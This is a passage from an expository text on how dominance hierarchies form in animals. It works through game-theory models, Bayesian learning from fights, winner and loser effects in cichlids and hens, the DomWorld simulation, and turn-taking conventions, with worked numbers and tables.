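| 0.2 | up to 1.75 times the RHP | from 1.75 to 4.5 times | above 4.5 times |
| 0.6 | up to 1.5 times | never | above 1.5 times |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

The possible outcomes depend on c_W + c_L, the total harm each fight does to the two animals. Sharing is possible only if this sum is below 1, the value of the resource, and constant fighting is possible only if it is below ½. If the sum is above 1, only some form of dominance remains of these outcomes, even between animals of almost equal strength. For two equal animals, the threshold of 1 is the same as in the basic Hawk–Dove game, where everyone escalates if the prize is worth more than the injury. Below that threshold, meeting repeatedly lets equal animals share what they would otherwise fight over.

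A dominance relationship can also exaggerate a small difference in fighting ability. If an animal wins 55% of fights and the penalty for losing is 1.2, it may take the whole resource every time. An observer who saw only that its opponent always gave way might think the animal was much stronger.

### Sixteen strategies in a tournament

An analysis of single rounds shows what each animal wants but not which rule it should follow over a long series. Such a rule can depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are infinitely many of them. Hall and colleagues kept mostly to rules that look back only one round. A rule of this kind needs five probabilities of playing dove, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Several well-known strategies fit this form:

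- Tit for Tat starts with dove and then copies the opponent's last move.
- Grim plays dove as long as both animals played dove in the last round, and otherwise plays hawk.
- Pavlov keeps its last move if it did well and changes it if it did badly.

They ran tournaments between nine simple strategies, which ignore who is stronger, and seven informed ones, in which an animal knows p_A from the start and bases its rule on it. Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.995, so the last round counted less than 1% as much as the first. The cost of losing was 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2.

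Sharing was evolutionarily stable only when fighting did little harm and the two animals had similar RHPs. Dominance relationships were stable in most other situations. When both animals followed the informed strategy Hall and colleagues identified as optimal, their fight payoffs determined whether they shared in every round, the stronger played hawk and the weaker dove in every round, or they fought in every round except the first.

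A simple strategy would do badly. Tit for Tat is good at maintaining sharing, but it fights back against a hawk whatever its chance of winning. A weaker animal that played Tit for Tat against a permanent hawk, with a 25% chance of winning and a cost of losing of 1.2, would lose about 133 over the 1,000 rounds, while one that always yielded would lose nothing. But an animal that always yielded would never get its half of the resource from an opponent that could have been made to share.

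How often dominance relationships form depends on how RHPs are distributed as well as on the costs. If RHPs follow an exponential distribution, with many weak animals and a few very strong ones, every value of p_A is equally likely. Using the dividing lines in the last table, about 27% of pairs would then share, 36% would fight constantly and 36% would be in a dominance relationship when the cost of losing is 0.2. With a cost of 0.6, 80% would be in a dominance relationship, and with a cost of 1.2 all of them would. If most animals were about equally strong, more pairs would share at the two lower costs. The claim that dominance is the usual result is therefore safest for species in which losing a fight costs more than the contested resource is worth.

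### Learning from fights

Animals seldom know their exact chance of winning. Hall and colleagues therefore also simulated animals that have to learn it by fighting. These animals know the costs and how p_A varies across all pairs, but not its value for their own pair. They update their beliefs after each fight.

The arithmetic is simple if every value of p_A is equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, an animal that has won w fights and lost l should estimate its chance of winning the next one as

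(w + 1)/(w + l + 2)

Before any fights, an animal estimates its chance of winning at ½. One loss lowers the estimate to ⅓, and a second loss lowers it to ¼. If the animal knows that most pairs are evenly matched, it should change its estimate more slowly. Both animals see the same fights, so their estimates always add up to 1, and one becomes more confident as the other becomes less so, without either having to signal anything.

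A hen that keeps yielding after one unlucky defeat doesn't know that she would have an even chance in a second fight. Given only that defeat, the probability that she is the weaker bird is 75%, so yielding is a sensible response to the evidence she has.

If such an animal cared only about the next fight, it would fight back against an opponent that keeps playing hawk as long as its estimated chance of winning was above c_L/(1 − c_W + c_L). When losing costs 0.2, this threshold is 18%, and the animal would yield after four straight losses. With a cost of 0.6, the threshold is 40%, and it would yield after one loss. With a cost of 1.2, the threshold is 57%, and it would yield without ever having fought.

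An animal with a long future should persist longer than that. Permanent dominance would bring it about 200 in later rounds, compared with a loss of 1.2 in one fight, so even a 1% chance that a single fight would settle the relationship in its favour would justify the risk. But the animal should eventually stop fighting, because each loss makes it less likely that the next fight will help.

The simulations confirmed this. The most successful learning strategies led to a limited period of assessment, followed by a stable relationship without fights. The length of the assessment depended on the cost of fighting and the difference between the animals' RHPs. Parker and Rubenstein had found that the same two factors matter within a single contest.

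A rule simpler than the ones in the simulations shows why the difference matters. Suppose two animals keep fighting until one of them is a set number of fights behind, and that animal then yields for good. The table gives the average number of fights, and in brackets how often the stronger animal ends up as the subordinate:

| Yields when behind by | Stronger wins 55% | Stronger wins 75% | Stronger wins 90% |
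|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fight | 1 (45%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (10%) |
| 2 fights | 4.0 (40%) | 3.2 (10%) | 2.4 (1.2%) |
| 3 fights | 8.8 (35%) | 5.6 (3.6%) | 3.7 (0.1%) |

When two animals are very unequal, a few fights are almost always enough to rank them correctly. When they are nearly equal, the stronger one still ranks below the weaker about a third of the time, even after nine fights. Such a pair has little reason to keep fighting if fights are very harmful, because being stronger gives so little advantage in any one fight.

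In this model, correct ranking does not increase the two animals' combined payoff, because one takes the whole resource and the other gets nothing, whichever ranks higher. Each fight lowers their payoffs by 0.1 and 1.2, a combined loss of 1.3 that they could avoid by tossing a coin. Each animal fights for the higher rank only to get the resource. Rank itself has no payoff, so the early aggression in these simulations does not come from a drive for dominance.

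Once one animal starts to yield, the two stop learning which of them is the better fighter, like the reward-learning program that stops challenging after an early loss. Here, stopping can be part of a good strategy, because learning more would require more fights. It would also make a hierarchy look very stable from outside. Masure and Allee's hens did not change places in 60 days, which may reflect how seldom they tested one another more than how accurately they had ranked themselves.

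Grewal and colleagues also conclude from their earlier version of the model that more contact can lead to less aggression over time, because animals that meet more often finish assessing one another sooner.

### From pairs to groups

The tournaments show that a strategy is stable against the others entered, but one that nobody entered might still displace it. Hall and colleagues published their software so that others could add strategies, but no finite tournament can test every possible strategy. Their result about sharing is more secure than their ranking of particular strategies, because the payoffs alone show that a weaker animal gains nothing by fighting back when its fight payoff is below 0.

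The model also covers only two animals at a time. If the stronger member of each pair always dominated, a group would form a perfectly linear hierarchy, because RHP is a single number by which all the animals can be ranked. Mistakes in assessment can produce circles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If three animals have RHPs of 9, 3 and 1, and one fight settles each pair for good, the stronger wins 75% of the time in the two closer pairs and 90% of the time in the third. About 11% of such trios would be circular, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided every fight. With RHPs closer together the share would approach 25%, but real groups have a smaller share than that. Animals of similar strength would therefore need longer assessment, or some source of order that a model of separate pairs leaves out. For example, they might learn from fights they watch, or carry the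 effects of one fight into the next with a different opponent.

Constant RHP is a more restrictive assumption. Animals in the model never get stronger or weaker, so they can safely stop checking their relative strength. The Chicago cockerel that lost his place after an eye injury does not fit this assumption. If his strength had recovered along with his eye, he was acting on outdated evidence. But he had no record of defeats against some of the birds he now yielded to, so a separate estimate for each opponent can't explain his behaviour. Either he had become a worse fighter, or losing to one bird had changed how he behaved towards all of them.

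## Winning and losing as causes of rank: fish groups and the DomWorld simulation

If losing to one bird can change how a cockerel behaves towards all the others, his rank depends partly on whom he happened to fight and when. Biologists still disagree about how much of the hierarchy in animal groups comes from differences in ability and how much from the effects of earlier wins and losses.

### How decisive ability would have to be

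The simplest explanation of a linear hierarchy is that animals rank in order of fighting ability. Landau, who devised the index of linearity, argued in 1951 that this explanation holds only if animals differ a lot in ability and these differences decide almost every contest. Chase and Lindquist call such conditions "stringent" and report that real animals rarely meet them.

To see why, suppose the better fighter in every pair has the same chance p of winning, and one contest settles each pair for good. With q = 1 − p, the chance that n animals form a perfect line, in any order, is the product of (pᵏ − qᵏ)/(p − q) for every k from 2 to n. The first row below, where coin tosses decide the contests, uses the earlier formula.

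| Better fighter wins | Perfect line among four | Perfect line among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.00001% |
| 75% | 51% | 0.008% |
| 90% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 97% | 70% |

A group of ten has 45 pairs, so even a 90% advantage in each of them leaves plenty of room for circles.

The table somewhat underestimates linearity, because the best and worst fighters in a real group differ by more than two neighbours in rank do, and an upset between neighbours only swaps their places. In a group of ten animals that each have twice the RHP of the next, the strongest has 512 times the RHP of the weakest. If their chances of winning are proportional to RHP, as in the model by Hall and colleagues, and one contest settles each pair, the group would still contain about six circular trios on average, and h would average 0.86, below the usual threshold for a strongly linear hierarchy. Real animals seldom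 differ this much. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) note in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* that most members of a group have abilities near the average, so many pairs are close to evenly matched.

The argument is weaker for animals that can spend a long time assessing each other. An animal with twice its opponent's RHP wins 67% of single fights, but if the two keep fighting until one is three wins ahead, the stronger animal is the one ahead 89% of the time.

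### The same fish, put together twice

If ability fixes rank, the same animals should form the same hierarchy every time. Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested this with *Metriaclima zebra*, an African cichlid fish, in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They let groups of four fish form hierarchies, separated the fish for two weeks so that they would forget one another, and then reunited each group.

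Chase and Lindquist report that the second hierarchy differed from the first in 73% of the groups. The *pecking order press release* for their paper adds that all four fish changed places in 18% of the groups. Ability clearly mattered. If luck alone had ranked the fish, only 4% of the groups (one in 24) would have repeated their order, but 27% did. Luck alone would also have made all four fish change places in 37.5% of the groups. But an explanation by ability alone has to account for the 73% of groups in which the order changed.

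Experiments with isolated pairs make it unlikely that the fish themselves had changed in two weeks. When 31 pairs went through the same separation, the same fish dominated both times in 94% of them. Within groups of four, only 75% of the pairs kept the same dominant fish. If pairs in a group had behaved like isolated pairs, and independently of one another, all six relationships would have repeated in about 69% of groups. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Chase, Tovey and Murch, 2003) likewise found that being in a group of three or four strongly affected the basic properties of dominance between two fish.

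Chase, Tovey and colleagues concluded that differences between the fish played a significant part, but that groups would not form linear hierarchies so often without social interaction. Their paper also compared hierarchies that formed in whole groups with hierarchies pieced together from separate meetings of two fish. According to Bayly (2006), the group hierarchies tend to be linear or nearly so, and the pieced-together ones do not. Isolated pairs give consistent results, but consistent results need not form a linear hierarchy. If A beats B because it is larger, B beats C because it is more skilful, and C beats A because it is more persistent, all three results could repeat every time and the trio would still be circular. Landau's difficulty is therefore worse than the calculations with RHP suggest, since they treat fighting ability as a single number.

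Size does predict rank well in some fish. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* reports that groups quickly formed hierarchies in which larger fish ranked higher. The zebra cichlid results show that ability does not always determine rank, but they do not rule out that it sometimes does.

### Winners, losers and bystanders

A winner effect means that a past win raises an animal's chance of beating a new opponent, and a loser effect means that a past loss lowers it. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues stress in *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance* that both effects are thought to work whoever the next opponent is. The effects therefore differ from an animal's memory of a particular rival. A loser effect could explain the Chicago cockerel's fall.

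These effects can be large. Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment on a cichlid species in which fish that had lost a previous contest lost again 87% of the time in isolated pairs. The species showed no winner effect. In most animals the effect of a single contest lasts minutes to hours, but a run of wins or losses can matter for much longer. Amazon mollies are small fish that reproduce by cloning. Those that had kept winning early in life ranked near the top of groups of three 20 weeks later, and those that had kept losing ranked near the bottom.

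Either effect can turn chance results into a linear hierarchy. Suppose A has beaten B, and C has yet to fight either of them. The trio becomes circular only if B beats C and C beats A. There is no circle if A's win helps it beat C, or if B's loss makes it lose to C.

Animals may also learn from contests they only watch, which biologists call a bystander effect. An animal that has lost to B and has seen A beat B can yield to A without a fight, which again prevents a circle. The Daily Cardinal's *one fish two fish dumb fish dead fish* (2007) describes an experiment by the biologist Russell Fernald and others, in which a male cichlid watched fights among five rivals, A to E. The researchers then placed him between two of them and measured how long he stayed near each, since such a fish prefers the rival that seems less dangerous. His choices matched the order from A, the strongest, to E, the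 weakest. The researchers attributed this to transitive inference, working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A ranks above C. Fernald pointed out that the fish got no reward for doing so.

It is much harder to show that winner and loser effects organize whole groups. After an earlier defeat, cichlids lost 87% of their contests in isolated pairs. In groups of four, where the effect is supposed to produce a hierarchy, they lost only 59%, which Chase and Lindquist report was not significantly different from 50%. Dehnen and colleagues add that most experiments use captive animals of similar size in newly formed groups, whereas wild groups usually have an established hierarchy that can outlast any of its members. The best evidence from the wild comes from savannah baboons. Researchers analysed over 15,000 interactions, collected over 15 years, and found support for winner and loser effects,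 though this does not show how much of the baboons' hierarchy the effects explain.

### Learning about oneself from a fight

A loss to one animal may affect the next fight, against another, because it carries information about the loser. Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, built a model on this idea. Their simulated animals each have a "size" between 1 and 100, which stands for everything that makes a good fighter and usually stays fixed. An animal can judge its opponent's size fairly well but starts with only a rough idea of its own. Before each contest it estimates its chance of winning and uses that number as its effort, because animals generally invest more in contests they expect to win. Its performance in the contest is

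w = 0.7 × size/100 + 0.3 × effort

and the animal with the lower performance wins with probability

½ × (lower w/higher w)^6.3

If two animals of size 50 both put in an effort of 0.5, they both perform at 0.5 and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them has recently lost and now thinks it is small, it gives up sooner, putting in an effort of only 0.3. Its performance drops to 0.44 and its chance of winning falls to 22%, even though it is as strong as before.

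After a contest, each animal updates its estimate of its own size by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible size by the chance that an animal of that size would have had the same result, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A win makes larger sizes more probable, and a loss smaller ones. This updating produced both winner and loser effects, which Perkes and Laskowski had not written into the model.

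The effects are larger when a result is more surprising. An animal of size 50 raised its estimate more after beating an opponent of size 60 than after beating one of size 40. Perkes and Laskowski compared this with a simpler rule, in which each win or loss moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the top or bottom of the scale. Under that rule, the opponent's size made no difference. The Bayesian animals also reacted less to a single result once they had a lot of experience. If real animals showed neither pattern, Bayesian updating would be an unlikely explanation of their winner and loser effects. Finding both would be weaker evidence for Bayesian updating, since other learning rules could produce them too.

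More recent contests also had a larger effect, as they do in many animals. An animal that lost and then won ended up with a higher estimate of its own size than one that won and then lost. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in, but here the order changed the evidence itself. An animal that had just lost put little effort into its next contest, and a win with little effort is a stronger sign of being large.

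Perkes and Laskowski then simulated groups of five that met in random order, without recognizing one another or watching other contests. When the animals differed in size, updating made their estimates more accurate. Smaller animals began to give up early against larger ones, contests became less intense, and the hierarchies became more linear and stable than those of animals that never updated. When all five were the same size, updating alone did not produce a linear hierarchy; the animals gradually learned that they were equal and kept contesting as equals.

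This result counts against the idea that winner and loser effects always turn equals into a hierarchy. In this model, an unlucky animal usually recovers, because even with low effort it sometimes wins and learns that it had underestimated itself. Perkes and Laskowski contrast this with a model that Fawcett and Johnstone published in 2010, in which animals could only be strong or weak and could only play hawk or dove. Those animals often got stuck playing dove, after which they learned nothing more. Recovery depends on whether a loser still gets evidence that could change its mind, and Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens, which did not peck back, would get very little.

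Individuals that started equal did form a linear hierarchy when Perkes and Laskowski let each win increase the winner's actual size. Dehnen and colleagues argue that ability and past results usually affect each other in animals. For example, the winner of a contest over food eats more and may be in better condition for the next one. In such a group, ability could predict rank very well even if the differences in ability began by chance.

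### A simulation in which every fight changes fighting power

DomWorld, which the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk developed in the 1990s, takes this feedback much further. Its agents are points that move through an unlimited space according to a fixed flowchart. An agent that finds another within its "personal space" fights it, and the loser flees. Otherwise the agent keeps moving, and it heads back towards the others if they are far away. In one version an agent first simulates the fight and attacks only if it wins the simulation, but van Haeringen and Hemelrijk used the simpler version, in which agents always attack.

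Each agent carries one number, DOM, which represents its fighting power. Agent i beats agent j with probability

DOM_i/(DOM_i + DOM_j)

After the fight, the winner's DOM rises by

(1 − the winner's chance of winning) × StepDom

and the loser's DOM falls by the same amount. StepDom is a constant that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk interpret as the intensity of aggression.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each start with a DOM of 20, and StepDom is 9. Each has a 50% chance of winning the first fight. If A wins, its DOM rises by 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, to 24.5, and B's falls to 15.5. A now has a 61% chance of winning the second fight. If A wins again, it gains only (1 − 0.6125) × 9 ≈ 3.5, because it was already more likely to win. That puts A at 28.0 and B at 12.0, so A has a 70% chance of winning a third fight. If B wins the second fight instead, it gains 0.6125 × 9 ≈ 5.5, which more than reverses A's first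 gain and leaves B at 21.0 and A at 19.0.

Under this rule, even the stronger agent's expected change is zero. An agent with a 90% chance of winning gains 0.9 from a win and loses 8.1 from a defeat, but it wins nine times as often as it loses. Agents become unequal because chance results accumulate. Two equal agents each move 4.5 points in opposite directions after every fight, while agents with chances of 90% and 10% each move only 1.6 points on average. Pairs therefore become unequal quickly and tend to stay unequal for a long time once a large gap has opened. A smaller StepDom slows these changes. With a StepDom of 1, A's first win would have raised its chance in the next fight only from 50% to 51%.

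### DomWorld agents and real hens

Lindquist and Chase (2009) recorded every peck in 14 groups of four hens. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran 14 groups of four DomWorld agents for 518 interactions each, the average for the hens, and looked for the same patterns. They also ran two reduced versions of the model. In one, agents had no positions in space and fought random opponents. In the other, DOM stayed fixed, so winning or losing had no further effect.

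In the table, a hierarchy counts as linear if the animals can be ranked so that each one won its latest fight against every animal below it. A burst is two or more attacks by one animal on the same opponent with no other fight in between.

| | Hens | Full DomWorld | Random opponents | Fixed DOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the hierarchy was linear | about 98% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Fights that reversed the pair's previous result | 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
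| Fights that were part of a burst | 49% | 52% | 28% | 48% |

The match in linearity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk raised StepDom until the agents' hierarchies were as linear as the hens', which first happened at a value of 9. They did not tune the model separately to match the other measures, so the similar number of bursts is stronger evidence. The top-ranking individual also often emerged early and kept its place in both hens and agents, including in 10 of the 14 simulated groups.

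The reduced versions also do not show that a linear hierarchy needs both space and winner and loser effects. Agents that fought random opponents formed slightly more linear hierarchies than those in the full model. Agents with fixed DOM formed linear hierarchies 96% of the time, but they started out very unequal, because Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk had given them the final DOM values that wins and losses had produced in runs of the full model. They therefore had the large and decisive differences in ability that Landau's argument requires. The comparison suggests that winner and loser effects can create such differences, which are then enough to keep the hierarchy in a group of four almost linear.

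Space had a clearer effect on how the agents behaved. When agents had positions in space, they reversed earlier results about half as often and attacked the same opponent repeatedly, probably because it was still nearby. The dominant agent also tended to be in the centre of the group, with lower-ranking agents further out. This happened because losers flee, so agents that often lose spend more time at the edge. The model had no rule that moved dominant agents to the centre, although an observer could easily have concluded that they preferred to be there.

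DomWorld did not reproduce some of the hens' behavior. The hens' longest burst had about 120 pecks, compared with 17 fights in DomWorld. When a lower-ranking hen pecked a higher-ranking one, the higher-ranking hen often pecked back at once, which the agents rarely did. About half of the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions. Only 9% of the agents' reversals came that early, slightly less than if they had been spread evenly. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that the differences arise because caged hens cannot flee as the agents can, and because a peck is a smaller event than a complete fight. They also suspect that the limits they set on DOM caused too many late reversals. They have not yet tested these explanations, though all are plausible.

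### Do hens keep track of the hierarchy?

Lindquist and Chase had reached a different conclusion using data from the same hens. They compared the hens' behaviour with the mathematical core of three winner–loser models, including DomWorld without its spatial part, and found that none fitted well. They argued that better models would need more sophisticated social cognition, such as recognizing individuals and inferring who would beat whom.

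The hens' hierarchies were less stable than a summary of who dominated whom would suggest. Chase and Lindquist report that about half of the groups became non-linear at least once in 12 hours of observation. One group switched between linear and non-linear five times on the first day and four times on the second. But circular trios did not last. Chase and Lindquist propose that two rules are enough to explain this pattern: every pair interacts, and circular trios become linear much faster than linear trios become circular. In their computer simulations, groups that followed these rules were like the hens, linear most of the time with brief interruptions.

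The second rule describes the hens well but does not explain why circles are so short-lived. A hen might notice a circle and correct it, or she might be more likely to beat an opponent that has recently lost to others. DomWorld agents do not recognize one another, watch other fights or make inferences, yet their hierarchies were linear as often as the hens' were. Linearity alone is therefore not evidence that hens know the hierarchy. The quick retaliation and the early clustering of reversals are better places to look for such evidence, because the hens and the agents differ in both.

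DomWorld also has no clock, so an agent that loses a fight keeps its lower DOM until its next fight, however long that takes. In real animals, a loser effect that wears off within an hour could accumulate in this way only if the animals fought often enough.

### No reward to compete for

A DomWorld agent has nothing to gain by winning, because its world has no food. Fights also carry no cost of injury, so neither V nor C has a counterpart in the model. The agent attacks whoever comes too close, regardless of how earlier attacks turned out. It does not learn to fight or to avoid fights, because the flowchart that governs its behavior stays fixed even as its DOM changes.

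DomWorld shows that a stable, nearly linear hierarchy can form among agents with no drive for dominance and no memory of particular opponents. But Hemelrijk built in both the agents' readiness to attack and the rule that winning makes further wins more likely, so the simulation cannot show that competition for resources would produce either. Showing that would require agents to have something to win and lose, as they do in models where responding to past wins is an equilibrium or can evolve.

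## Dominance as a convention between equals

Hemelrijk programmed the winner and loser effects into DomWorld. In two papers in 2003, Van Doorn, Hengeveld and Weissing studied whether animals would come to treat an earlier win as a reason to fight, and an earlier loss as a reason to yield, without being programmed to do so and when the earlier fight had not changed either animal's strength. Kura, Broom and Kandler describe that work and compare it with their own model in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (2016).

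Van Doorn and colleagues modelled individuals that are identical and remain so however often they fight. When two of them meet again, each can base its move only on the result of their latest meeting. That result is an uncorrelated asymmetry, since it does not affect who would win another fight. They nevertheless found several evolutionary equilibria in which it affects behaviour. In one, earlier winners are more likely to escalate and earlier losers less likely. In another, the loser of a fight takes the higher rank. Zeng argues more generally in *Dominance in humans* that if individuals can switch between hawk and dove, selection can favour using even arbitrary differences within a pair to coordinate who plays which.

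### Why the loser keeps yielding

Such a short memory allows few strategies. In the simplest case, a strategy consists of three probabilities of playing hawk: at the first meeting, after winning the last meeting, and after losing it. With V = 4 and C = 10, animals that ignore the past play hawk 40% of the time in all three situations. Under the dominance rule, an animal always plays hawk after a win and never after a loss.

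A simplified version of the game shows when this rule is stable. Suppose the chance of meeting again is the same after every meeting, so that the pair always expects n more meetings, including the current one. The last winner takes the prize each time without a fight and has no reason to change. The last loser gets nothing as long as it yields. If it fights, it has an even chance of winning, because the two are equally strong. Winning would give it the prize now and at every later meeting, since both animals follow the latest result. Losing would reduce its payoff by C, and it would remain the last loser. On average, fighting once is therefore worth (nV − C)/2 to the loser, so it should keep yielding only if C is greater than nV.

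With V = 4 and C = 10, a dominance relationship is stable only if the pair expects fewer than 2.5 meetings. If they expect two, rebelling lowers the subordinate's payoff by 1 on average. If they expect ten, it raises the payoff by 15. The model therefore explains dominance among hens poorly, since hens meet every day. It fails because its rule makes a relationship too easy to overturn: one lucky win turns the subordinate into the dominant.

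Yielding can remain stable between animals that meet repeatedly if fights are so dangerous that even a long run of future prizes isn't worth the risk, or if the animals remember more. If both treat their first result as final and ignore later upsets, a subordinate that rebels can win only the current prize. Fighting then has an expected payoff of (V − C)/2, or −3, so yielding is stable however often they meet. Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens seem closer to this second case, since they appeared to settle at their first meeting which bird would dominate.

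Making the first result permanent also makes the first meeting more important. If the pair expects 100 meetings, the first decides who gets prizes worth 400 in total, so both animals escalate. They average (400 − 10)/2 = 195 each, compared with 120 if they had no order and played hawk 40% of the time at every meeting. But over four meetings, the same rule gives them an average of only 3 each, compared with 4.8 without an order. The break-even point is (C/V)² meetings, here 6.25. With fewer meetings, the animals lose more by fighting over rank than they save by having ranks. An arbitrary cue that both can see before they fight, such as who arrived first, would let them avoid the first fight as well.

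### The reverse rule and taking turns

When two animals fight equally well, each has an even chance of winning, so the mathematics is the same whether the winner or the loser becomes dominant, absurd as the second rule may seem. Suppose the loser of the latest fight plays hawk from then on and the winner plays dove. If the subordinate, who won last time, starts another fight, it may win the prize again and remain subordinate, or it may get hurt and become dominant. Starting the fight is again worth (nV − C)/2 on average, so the reverse rule is stable under exactly the same condition as the normal one.

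Outside the model, the reverse rule can be exploited, because either animal would gain by losing on purpose if it could do so without getting hurt, and winning on purpose is harder. Small differences in strength also favour the normal rule, because they make the winner of one fight slightly more likely to win the next. These reasons may explain why biologists do not see hens rise in rank by losing, but neither applies when two animals are identical and fight in earnest.

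If animals also count taking the prize unopposed as a win, the reverse rule leads them to take turns instead. The last winner yields, so the other animal takes the prize, becomes the last winner, and yields next time.

*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues) defines turn-taking as coordination in which two individuals obtain a resource alternately without costly fights, and notes that models of animal conflict have largely ignored it. Turn-taking is a serious alternative to dominance. With V = 4, both arrangements yield an average of 2 per animal per meeting once the fighting stops, but under dominance one animal gets 4 and the other gets 0 at every meeting, while under turn-taking each gets 4 at every second meeting.

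Turn-taking is also harder to upset. An animal that fights out of turn and wins only gets its prize one meeting early, since it then has to yield at the next. It risks an injury for very little. In the table, all four rules apply to equal fighters:

| Rule | Average gain to the yielding animal from fighting once | It keeps yielding if |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the latest fight dominates | (nV − C)/2 | C is above nV |
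| Loser of the latest fight dominates | (nV − C)/2 | C is above nV |
| Winner of the first fight dominates for good | (V − C)/2 | C is above V |
| The two take turns | less than (V − C)/2 | C is above V, or somewhat lower |

Turn-taking is fairer and more stable than a pecking order, but one reason hens don't use it is that it needs a memory that is always up to date. A dominant hen does the same thing every time she meets a given subordinate, so it doesn't matter if both have forgotten their last ten meetings. Two animals that take turns have to agree about who went last. If the one that ate last forgets, both will think it is their turn, and they will fight. In a flock of 13 in which every pair took turns separately, each hen would have to keep 12 records and update one after every meeting. The flock could share a single queue instead, but then each hen would have to know what happened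 at meetings between others.

Unequal strength is another obstacle to taking turns. In Hall and colleagues' model of sharing, a stronger animal has little reason to leave anything to a weaker one that would lose by fighting back. Likewise, a weaker animal can count on getting its turn only to the extent that it is willing to defend it.

Animals can learn to alternate when their food depends on it. Leimar and McNamara describe an old experiment in which pairs of rats took turns sitting on a platform, which let the other rat feed without getting an electric shock. In experiments with payoffs like those of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, rats often ended up not cooperating. The platform experiment shows that rats can keep track of turns, but it provides little evidence about contests, because neither rat could have got more food by attacking the other than by waiting for it to return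 to the platform.

### What a group has to remember

Van Doorn and colleagues extended their model from pairs to larger groups, in which individuals still had only limited information about earlier fights. They again found several equilibria, including one with winner and loser effects.

In an isolated pair, a rule based on the last result always gives the two animals opposite roles, because one's last win is the other's last loss. This is no longer guaranteed in a group, where each may have last met a different opponent. If every member of a large group escalates after a win and yields after a loss, whoever the opponent was, half of the members will be recent winners, since every meeting has one winner and one loser. A quarter of all meetings will then bring two recent winners together and end in fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is more than the 16% among animals that follow no rule.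 The rule would also be unstable, because a recent winner would face an opponent that escalates half the time, and yielding is the better move whenever that chance is above 40%.

The rule works better in a small group, because an animal often meets the same opponent twice in a row. In a large group, an animal's last result hardly helps it predict what a stranger will do, so equals need to recognise one another or share some visible mark of rank to avoid fights by convention. Winner and loser effects that apply to any opponent make more sense if a result is also evidence of the animal's own strength, as in the model by Perkes and Laskowski, or if it changes that strength.

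Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, studied a Hawk–Dove game in which equally strong players differ only in their identities, and each can memorise the identities of a limited number of others. A player can choose a separate move for each player it has memorised, but must use a single move against everyone else because it cannot tell them apart. Huang and Wu assume that the identities already have a linear ranking and that players have a convention of playing hawk against those ranked below them and dove against those ranked above. Players do not need to know the whole ranking, only how to act towards those they recognise.

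They then looked for the stable arrangement with the highest total payoff. When players have a large enough memory, this arrangement is a linear hierarchy. If players can memorize only one identity, the best arrangement in small populations is despotism, in which one individual dominates all the others, who are unranked among themselves. Huang and Wu conjectured that a medium-sized memory might favour three classes, and their simulations supported this.

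In a linear hierarchy, each player needs to recognise at most half of the others. Among five players, the top one can play hawk against everybody and the bottom one dove against everybody, so neither needs to recognise anyone. The second needs to recognise only the first, and can play hawk against the rest. The fourth needs to recognise only the fifth, and can play dove against the rest. The middle player must recognise either the two above it or the two below. Remembering two opponents is therefore enough in a hierarchy of five, and remembering six is enough in a flock of 13, which is well within a hen's ability.

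Even if each of the five players can recognise only one other, the four subordinates can all recognise the despot, which settles four of the ten pairs. In the other six pairs, with V = 4 and C = 10, each player escalates 40% of the time. About 10% of all meetings therefore end in a fight, compared with 16% without any order.

This model explains what a group must remember to keep a hierarchy, but not how one forms, because the ranking is there from the start. If each pair of equals settled its relationship by a coin toss, only 37.5% of groups of four would have a linear hierarchy, and a convention about pairs does not raise that share. Huang and Wu also choose among the stable arrangements by total payoff. They suggest that a population with a hierarchy may outcompete other populations, which is possible but relies on selection between groups, which Maynard Smith and Price thought was seldom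 effective.

Remembering identities is also different from remembering results. Huang and Wu compare their work with a 2018 model by Doi and Nakamaru, whose agents differ in RHP, count their past wins and losses, and can make transitive inferences. Doi and Nakamaru found that when fighting carries only a small penalty, agents that combine these inferences with a limited memory have an advantage, because they quickly form a hierarchy and avoid further fights. The hierarchy may not match their fighting ability, but the agents only need to agree on it to avoid fights.

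### When losing makes an animal weaker

Kura and colleagues also start with identical individuals, but theirs come to differ as they interact. In their main example, winning a fight raises an animal's RHP by 10% and losing one lowers it by 10%. If an animal yields, its own RHP stays the same and its opponent's rises by 10%. As in the model by Hall and colleagues, the chances of winning a fight are proportional to RHP. Every animal knows its own RHP and its opponent's.

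In Dugatkin's earlier models of this kind, the modeller gave all animals the same fixed level of aggression. Kura and colleagues let it evolve. Each animal has a threshold and fights only if its RHP divided by its opponent's is at least that high. Between two animals that started out equal, this ratio depends only on how many more fights one has won than the other, so the threshold determines when an animal gives up. For example, an animal with a threshold of 0.6 keeps fighting when it is two wins behind (a ratio of 0.67) and yields when it is three behind (0.55).

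After 20 meetings, the payoff to each animal is the natural logarithm of its RHP. These are some of the average payoffs, starting from an RHP of 10:

| Gives up when behind by | Opponent gives up at 1 | Opponent gives up at 3 | Opponent gives up at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fight | 3.20 | 2.73 | 2.60 |
| 2 fights | 3.44 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| 3 fights | 3.50 | 2.89 | 2.69 |
| 4 fights | 3.51 | 2.87 | 2.67 |
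| 5 fights | 3.50 | 2.84 | 2.62 |

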